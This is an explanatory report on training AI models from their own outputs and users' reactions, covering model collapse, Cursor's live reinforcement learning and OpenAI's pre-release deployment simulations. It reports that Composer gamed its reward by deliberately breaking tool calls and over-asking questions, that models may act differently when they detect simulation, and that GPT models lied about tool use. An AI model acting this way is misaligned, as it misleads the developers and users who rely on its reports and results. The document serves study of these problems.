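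- In Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes to their goals on a walled grid. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good.

The team started with Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, and asked it to solve every task. A program called VAL checked the plans. The team kept only the successful traces, each consisting of the model's reasoning and its plan, and added successes from earlier generations. If several traces solved the same task, they kept the one with the shortest plan, breaking ties by choosing the one with the least reasoning. They then fine-tuned the next generation on this collection and repeated the process for five rounds. According to the paper's appendix, each generation started again from the original Qwen model, although the main text describes training each one from the previous generation.

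The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks each generation solved, averaged over three runs of the whole experiment.

| Puzzle | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the final models still failed at least 79% of the tasks. But they had become more consistent, with the number of Rovers tasks solved in all three runs rising from 1 to 105.

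Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long, so the longer plans probably came from harder tasks rather than wasted moves. Corrêa and colleagues think solutions to easy tasks taught the next model enough to solve slightly harder ones, whose solutions then became training data.

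To measure the filter's contribution, the team repeated the Blocksworld experiment without discarding failures. The fifth generation solved 79.3 tasks, a gain only about a quarter as large as with the filter, although it had trained on 4,017 traces instead of 356. Some of the original improvement therefore came from practice with the format, but most depended on discarding failures.

The team tested the models on the same tasks used to produce the training data. That data had one trace for each of 356 tasks, and the fifth generation solved fewer than half that number, so the models were not simply reciting solutions. A test on new puzzles of the same kind would still give a better estimate of the gain. The filter was also far more reliable than most users, because VAL checks every step of a plan, while someone who posts a chatbot's answer may only think it is right.

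### Why keeping good outputs acts as a reward

Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the outputs that pass a filter is a form of reinforcement learning. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives output y to prompt x. The reward R is 1 if someone keeps the output and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the average reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

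To improve J, the developer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, which gives:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R\,\nabla\pi_\theta=\sum_y \pi_\theta\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=E\left[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right]$$

Nobody can add up every possible output, so an algorithm called REINFORCE estimates this average from N outputs that the model has written. Discarded outputs have a reward of 0 and drop out of the sum, leaving the N₊ outputs that someone kept:

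$$\widehat{\nabla J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{kept}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning ignores rewards. It lowers the average loss on the kept outputs:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{kept}}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \widehat{\nabla J}=-\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla L$$

Gradient descent on L therefore moves in the same direction as gradient ascent on J, and only the step length differs. If 150 of 1,000 outputs pass the filter, the REINFORCE step is 0.15 times as long as the step on L.

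The match with reinforcement learning is exact only while the outputs come from the model being trained. Text from an older model needs an extra weight, which is the older model's probability of writing it divided by the current model's. Training on a mixture of old and new outputs is still a kind of reinforcement learning, but the effective reward is no longer 1 or 0.

An invented example shows what this reward can do. Suppose a model answers half of all health questions cautiously and half confidently. Users publish 10% of the cautious answers and 20% of the confident ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 cautious and 100 confident ones go online. If the next model learns only from these and copies their proportions, it will answer confidently two-thirds of the time. In general, if p is the share of confident answers now, the next share is:

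$$p'=\frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The ratio of confident to cautious answers doubles in each round, and after five rounds 97% of answers are confident. Nobody decided that confident answers were better, and the calculation does not depend on whether the answers are true.

Ferbach and colleagues derived a similar result for users who choose one output from many. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its appeal. After t rounds, the model is the same as one trained by RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. OpenAI used that penalty to keep InstructGPT close to its starting point, but in this case the penalty weakens with every round.

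### A reward nobody has inspected

People publish chatbots' answers for their own reasons, and no document describes those reasons for a safety team to check. By contrast, when OpenAI added a reward for thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o, its staff knew what the reward measured and could change its weight. Meta's engineers chose the threshold when they trained on their characters' highest-scoring replies.

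The main risk that Corrêa and colleagues see in their result is that the hidden reward could conflict with safety training, and that any bias in what people select could build up over generations of models. For example, people might post a chatbot's rude replies because they are funny and almost never post a polite refusal. A model pre-trained on those posts would be somewhat more inclined to be rude, and post-training would have to correct that.

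Developers filter web text and apply their own rewards after pre-training, which gives them some protection. The planning experiment did not test whether those measures are enough.

People could also exploit the hidden reward deliberately. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who tampered with 20% of the choices between generated images. The tampering misdirected later models, even when their training data included a limited amount of real data.

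Users' tastes may also change as they get used to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which preferences move towards the average output after each round. If training uses only the outputs that people choose, an output with a large enough early lead eventually replaces all the others, and users come to prefer it. A different output could have won from a different start, so the winner's popularity would not show that it was the best. With enough fixed reference data in every round, the system instead reaches the same balance wherever it starts.

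### How repeated training loses rare cases

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied training on model outputs without any selection. They define model collapse as a process in which each generation's outputs pollute the next one's training data. Models first lose rare cases, and later their outputs become much less varied and bear little resemblance to the original data. Ilia Shumailov and his coauthor Yarin Gal later worked on the planning experiment.

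Rare cases can disappear from training data by chance alone. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and a model has learned that proportion exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about the disease or pass that knowledge on. Real models also make errors, which can add to the loss.

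Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation of the model on the previous generation's output. Performance got worse over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round's training data, performance fell only slightly.

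The models generated their text using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This probably made the loss faster, because unusual phrases were less likely to survive than with random sampling.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues' harsher test replaced all the old data in every round, but developers are more likely to add new text to what they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two practices by pre-training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous set, the loss on test stories rose. When the team added them to the existing set, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely new stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the advantage did not come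 only from having more text.

A simple statistical model explains the difference. When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When new data is added to the old, each batch is a smaller share of the whole, and round i adds error in proportion to 1/i². The total then never exceeds about 1.64 times the error added in the first round.

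Keeping the original data did not always work perfectly. In an experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses faded from the generated pictures. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites later work showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

### Why fresh human text matters

Keeping old human text can limit the damage, but it gives a model nothing new to learn. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated what fresh human text adds. They studied a simplified language model that estimates the probability of each possible next token by counting. R_t is its expected squared error after round t, n_t is the number of training examples in that round, and α_t is the share of them that people have newly written. The rest come from the previous model. V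 is the error that learning from a single human-written example would leave, so the first model's error is V divided by its number of examples. Later errors follow this formula:

$$R_t=\frac{V}{n_t}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\right)(1-\alpha_t)^2R_{t-1}$$

The first term is the error from learning from a limited sample. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which shrinks as the share of human text grows. If every round has 1,000 examples, the formula gives these long-run results.

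| Share of fresh human text | Long-run error, compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 48 times |
| 10% | 5.2 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | The same |

If training sets stay the same size, no later model can have a lower error than the first. If they keep growing and the share of fresh human text stays above some fixed minimum, the error eventually falls to zero, though it may rise first. For example, with 10% fresh text and a training set that doubles every round, the error rises to 1.31 times its original level and doesn't fall below the original level until the fifth round. A developer who stopped after two rounds would mistake this temporary rise for model collapse.

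The human share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly and the training sets grow quickly enough. But Bakshi and Chakraborty find that without any fresh human text, later models end up worse than the first, even if developers keep all the old data.

Their experiment with a GPT-2-style model and film plots from Wikipedia gave broadly consistent results. Performance fell severely when the model was trained only on model-written plots, but stayed roughly the same when the old data was kept. It improved in one of the two settings with fresh human-written plots, though the paper is inconsistent about which one.

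Researchers disagree about whether accumulation avoids collapse partly because they define collapse differently. Accumulation keeps error from growing without limit, which is how Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse, but later models still end up worse than the first, which is enough to count as collapse for Bakshi and Chakraborty. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and whether that is true also depends on the definition. In the fixed-size case above, a small share causes a lasting but small loss.

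### How a filter changes the result

The formula relies on Bakshi and Chakraborty's assumption that only human text adds new information to the data. The planning models improved without fresh human solutions, but this does not contradict the formula, because VAL supplied new information each time it accepted or rejected a plan. A user who runs a piece of code before posting it also supplies new information.

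Collapse studies mostly measure how closely a model matches the original data, while the planning study counted correct plans. A model can solve more puzzles while losing rare words or unusual ways of writing. Corrêa and colleagues continued for ten rounds and saw no sign of imminent collapse in planning, but they do not know whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that filtering synthetic data can improve a retrained model in the short term, depending on how biased and how selective the filter is.

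Human text can limit the effect of a bad filter. In the example with health questions, suppose half of each training set is human text that is evenly split between cautious and confident answers. The share of confident answers then settles at about 64%, above the 50% in the human text, instead of approaching 100%.

### What remains unmeasured about web text

None of these experiments used a training set like those used for commercial models. To apply their results, a developer would need to know how much of its web text came from models and how much fresh human text it adds each time. DeepSeek-R1's appendix reports many OpenAI answers on some pages but does not give their share of the text. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite an estimate that language models contributed to 5% of Wikipedia, but one closely edited site does not represent the rest of the web well. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting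 model-written text, points out that earlier studies of collapse do not provide a way to judge a collection of unlabelled text.

The effect depends on which outputs people choose to publish, as well as on the share of model outputs in the training data. Corrêa and colleagues assume that people mostly share correct answers, and use VAL in place of people to select them. The assumption is reasonable for code that has to run, but less so for medical advice or jokes. Bakshi and Chakraborty suggest that poor models contaminate the web less because people publish fewer of their outputs. This would help prevent collapse, but not when users fail to notice the mistakes.

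Detectors could help filter out model-written text. Suppose people wrote half of the pages in a collection, and a detector wrongly discards 10% of those pages while letting through 20% of the model-written ones. The human share rises from 50% to 82%, and 55% of the pages remain. But the detector filters pages by who wrote them, regardless of whether they are correct, so it would also discard most of the working formulas and tested code that make published model outputs worth learning from.

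## Coding agents trained on live sessions, and whose data is used, 2025–2026

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, retrained a model on how programmers reacted to its suggestions and put it back into the editor within hours. Meta's AI characters also learned from their users, but more slowly, with eight deployed versions in about eight months. An answer posted on a forum may take a year or more to reach a later model's training data.

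### Learning when to suggest code

Cursor Tab predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and by September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) contrasts Cursor's method with the usual one, in which model developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a named model every few months.

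Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore had to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, seems to have used a separate model for this. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

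Cursor trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

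The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 old suggestions, for example, they would still have accepted about 25 from the new model, but rejected 54 instead of 75. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, but the figures are little evidence that the model had become better at writing code.

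### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with the same kind of gradient estimate that Corrêa and colleagues used to explain the implicit reward in published outputs. As in their proof, the estimate is exact only if the data is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model being trained. After even one update, the existing data is slightly out of date because it comes from the previous version.

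Suppose the old version made a certain suggestion in 80% of similar situations, and training has reduced this to 20%. The suggestion appears four times as often in the old data as it would in data from the new version, so an update that treats the old data as fresh gives it four times too much weight. A developer can correct for this by reweighting the data, but the data will still contain almost no reactions to mistakes the old version almost never made.

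To collect on-policy data for Tab, Cursor has to release each new version to users and record their reactions. In September 2025, this took one and a half to two hours for each training step. Release is therefore part of Tab's training, whereas in the work described so far, developers mostly released a model after training it.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can search a codebase, edit files and run commands to complete a task. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave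 differently in the simulated one.

In March 2026, Cursor described how it also trains Composer on live sessions, a method it calls real-time RL. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it to users if it hasn't become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day. This keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, which Jackson and colleagues say reduces the risk of over-optimisation.

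One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines of code for its tasks, compared with 7 to 10 for two widely used public benchmarks. The instructions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055. In one task, the engineer writes that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs and fix it. The agent has to work out that another tool introduced the bug while converting the code. Cursor regularly adds harder tasks as its engineers hand more work to agents, so use of the product affects the tests as well as the rewards.

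Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the figures are the company's own, and the company gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting values. If the percentages are relative and 10 in 100 exchanges had led to a complaint before, the new figure would be about 9.7 in 100. Faster responses might explain part of the drop in complaints, since people are less patient with a slow assistant.

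Live training is also inefficient. In simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training system can compare the attempts. With a real user it gets one attempt, and if that fails, nobody can tell whether the model did badly or the task was very hard. Jackson and colleagues therefore need large batches to see any progress. Cassano explains that simulated training can also continue on slightly outdated attempts, but live training has to wait for fresh data while expensive chips sit idle.

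A failed experiment wastes only computing time in simulation, but in live training it spoils a user's work. The model must also be good before its first live session, or people won't use it and it will have no reactions to learn from. Cassano says this is why Cursor can't build a model from scratch this way. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, calls the live stage "the cherry on top".

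### How Composer exploited its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. Live training gives a model more opportunities for it, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or turns it into rewards. Cursor describes two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an example with a broken call is discarded. Training probably discouraged real attempts at such tasks without penalizing broken calls, so broken calls became relatively more common. Cursor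 fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as failures.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Each question could look sensible on its own, since good programmers also ask when a request is unclear. But the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, though they do not say exactly what they changed.

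Tab's reward was similar in that showing no suggestion earned 0. That is reasonable for an autocomplete tool, because the programmer can keep typing, but a programmer who has asked an agent to fix a bug gets nothing useful from an unnecessary question. Meta had the opposite problem with its AI characters, because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to useful clarifying questions. Developers can therefore reward clarifying questions too much or too little, depending on which user reaction they count.

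Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes reward hacking in simulated training, where the model had to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. Cursor's monitoring tools revealed that in one case the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

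But the argument holds only for failures that users notice and react to in a way the system records. It also requires a reward that matches what users want, and both of Composer's hacks happened because the reward didn't. Cursor's staff caught the drop in editing because they had thought to monitor how often the model edited code.

### Harms that take longer than five hours

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to show that a program won't run or that the user has undone the change, but many of the problems that make software expensive to maintain take longer to appear. If Composer writes a login page with a security hole, the programmer may keep the code. The edit then counts as a success, and the reward for it may affect dozens of later versions of Composer before anyone finds the hole.

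The same is true of code that works today but that nobody on the team understands, or a payment system that miscalculates tax once a year. Some harms never reach the programmer, such as a leak of customers' personal data from the finished product. An edit is also more likely to stay in the codebase if nobody reads it, so the first measure in Cursor's table could improve because programmers have become less careful.

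Rare failures are also hard to detect because a version may be replaced before they occur. If one version deletes a user's files by mistake once in 100,000 sessions, and Cursor replaces it after 50,000 sessions, there is a 61% chance that the failure never happens in that time. If later versions have the same fault, the incidents will be scattered among them, and staff may not connect the incidents.

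Small declines can also add up. Suppose each new version writes secure code 0.2% less often than the last, a difference too small for a test to detect. After 150 versions, about a month at one every five hours, the rate would be 26% lower. If staff compared each version only with the one before, every version would pass. They could catch the decline by also comparing each new version with a fixed version from several months earlier.

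Short cycles do have a safety advantage, because staff can release a correction the same day they discover a fault. OpenAI needed about 24 hours just to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. A company can also combine fast updates with slower checks, such as a security review of code that Composer wrote three months ago. The results would be too late to be on-policy but could still improve the tests.

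Cursor expects user feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents work for hours without supervision, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano says that Cursor is trying to shorten its cycle for now but will eventually have to lengthen it.

### Whose sessions a developer may use

Jackson and colleagues do not say whose sessions they train on. Cursor offers a privacy mode that keeps a user's code out of training, so the data can't come from all users.

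The large developers treat individuals and businesses differently. OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but uses business customers' data only if they agree to share it. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default, announced that it would ask users of its free, Pro and Max plans for permission to do so. The request also covered use of its coding agent, Claude Code, on those plans. The permission switch was on by default, so users who clicked through without reading gave permission. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if a user allows training and for 30 days if not. The change did not apply to its business plans or its API.

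Google's terms for the Gemini app in late 2025 also allowed it to use individuals' activity by default. Google deleted this activity after 18 months unless the user chose another period, but it kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. It did not train its general models on data from Workspace customers, mostly businesses and schools, without permission. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would start training on the sessions of individual Copilot users in April unless they opted out. The change did not apply to customers on its Business and Enterprise plans.

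All four companies therefore rely mainly on data from individuals who either left a setting unchanged or actively agreed. It is hard to know how many of them made a real choice. With code, the person using the account may also lack the right to give permission. An employee who pastes their employer's source code into a personal account may share it for training even though the employer's own contract forbids this.

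Faster training gives programmers less time to withdraw a session they have shared before it is used. With a five-hour training cycle, a session shared at nine in the morning could be used to train a new version by mid-afternoon. Deleting the session that evening can keep it out of later training runs, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

### How exclusions skew the data

Leaving out businesses' sessions protects their code but makes some kinds of work much less well represented in the training data than others. In an invented example, companies account for 600 of every 1,000 sessions and individuals for 400. Half of the companies' sessions involve a large, old codebase, compared with a tenth of the individuals' sessions. Such codebases appear in 34% of all sessions but only 10% of those available for training.

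Suppose an update raises the success rate by 2 percentage points on small projects and lowers it by 5 on large, old ones. The average success rate would rise by 1.3 points in the sessions available for training but fall by about 0.4 points across all users. The businesses whose data the developer had promised not to use would lose the most.

The people who opt out are probably unusual too, since someone working on medical records has more reason to do so than someone building a game. Tests can correct for some of this bias. CursorBench includes large changes to real codebases, so it might reveal that an update only helped small projects. But its tasks come from engineers at an AI company, whose code and habits may be quite different from those of engineers at a bank. A developer could also pay companies to share their data, or look separately at how business customers fare in A/B tests.

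### Whether usage data gives a lasting advantage

If live sessions improve a model and a better model attracts more users, a company with many users could stay ahead of its rivals. Dzhulgakov makes a version of this case, saying that the most valuable thing an application company has is data on how people use its product, and that training a model on it works better than writing longer prompts. His company sells the infrastructure for such training, so he has an interest in the claim. But Cursor produced a competitive coding model this way with, in Cassano's words, "tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions".

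In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to give SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The price does not show what the usage data was worth, because the deal also included Cursor's staff, its customers and a business that was reportedly earning more than $2 billion a year.

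Cursor's reasons for selling suggest that data alone was not enough. In April, it said a lack of computing power was holding back its models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) said that access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, would let it build stronger models.

Cursor's models also depended heavily on an outside base model and synthetic tasks. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention this when it launched Composer 2, and some users objected when they found out. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had come from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor used 25 times as many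 synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, which suggests that live sessions did not supply everything the model needed.

Cursor's next step was a model trained from scratch with SpaceX. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* puts its training computation at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. With that much more computation, it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from Cursor's data.

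The method is also easy to copy. Within six weeks of Jain's post about Tab, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the reinforcement learning system RLinf, discussed training a code completion model in the same way. Cursor's rivals have popular coding tools too, so they can also collect sessions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a different approach, which is to train on code from nearly 10 million repositories and then release only improvements that hold up in developers' real work.

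Old sessions also lose value quickly. Because training needs on-policy data, users' reactions to last year's Composer are of limited use for training this year's, although they can still show which tasks people bring. Meta's preference models went out of date within months for a similar reason. A company's advantage therefore depends more on keeping its users than on how many old sessions it has stored.

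Cursor's users came partly for other companies' models, which gave those companies some power over Cursor. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November and to provide no new models before then.

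OpenAI did not say it was worried about usage data, but the two issues are connected. When a programmer uses an OpenAI model in Cursor, the session contains the code the model wrote and the programmer's reaction to it. A rival that trained on such sessions would learn from both. OpenAI's rules on the use of its outputs are meant to limit this, but OpenAI has to trust the company that holds the sessions to follow them.

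OpenAI extended the deadline on the day it was due to expire, and on 2 December it reversed the decision. Its models would stay in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and more developers and businesses would get access to Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new agreement includes stronger protections for how others can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has explained what the protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion.

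If those guesses are right, each company valued access to the other's customers or models more than it feared what the other might learn. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX has also kept models from Anthropic and Google in Grok Build. Offering them helps keep programmers in its editor, but a programmer who chooses Claude for a task doesn't provide on-policy data for SpaceX's own models.

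## Predicting a new model's misbehaviour from old conversations, 2025–2026

Cursor learns how programmers react to a new version of Composer by releasing it to them. OpenAI has tried to learn about a new model before release by having it write the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. With enough conversations, staff can estimate how often the model will misbehave in use. This method tests the new model itself, unlike the earlier forecasts of benchmark scores and task lengths, which extended a trend from past models.

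### What ordinary safety tests leave out

Developers usually choose safety-test prompts because they are difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes results on "challenging" prompts, which come from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21% of those about harassment. In ordinary use, OpenAI later found harassment in about 0.063% of replies. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates don't represent normal traffic. Developers can use the test to compare how well two models handle hard cases, but not to estimate how many users will get a disallowed reply.

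Testing with difficult prompts can also fail to reveal a problem. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored perfectly on the challenging prompts about extremism, but all four occasionally produced extremist content in use. The measured rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

Testers often collect only one reply to each prompt, which can miss harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

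### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI published an early form of its method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. According to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI's researchers could predict whether a type of misbehaviour would become much more common. They also reported two deceptive habits of GPT-5.1: asking for needless confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

The company then piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It estimated that about 47 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, and expected fewer in real use because other safeguards would catch some. The later count was 63 per 100,000.

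Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full account. Two of the team, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. The new method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
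2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the team adds any important ones to its list.
4. Another model grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, which the team freezes.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

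Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for hotels in Lyon, got a list, and then asked it to check which was cheapest. The team removes GPT-5.2's answer to the second request, and GPT-5.4 writes its own. If GPT-5.4 claims to have checked a website it never opened, the grader marks this as lying about tools.

If K of N simulated replies are bad, the forecast is:

$$p=\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

The extra half keeps the forecast above zero when the sample contains no failures. With none in 100,000 replies, for example, the forecast is 0.5 per 100,000.

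The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks in use. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. It used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to train on them, and left out business accounts, the API and anything with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

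The team made only some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts before release. It registered a first set in early March, made the simulation more realistic, and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so it could not have fitted either set to the results. But a manager deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set. The team made its "forecasts" for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from old data, long after those models were released.

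### How good the forecasts were

The team compared the simulation with the challenging prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model, 27 cases in all. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

The two methods gave different results in five of those cases, and the simulation was right every time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts predicted no change because every model had a perfect score. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

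Counting only large changes also favours the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. But mistakes about small changes matter less, and some of those changes may have been noise.

The simulation also estimates the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies, chosen to include both successes and failures.

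| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had planned to test whether these forecasts were better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. For each category, it scored a forecast p against the K bad replies found among N real ones:

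$$-\frac1N\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

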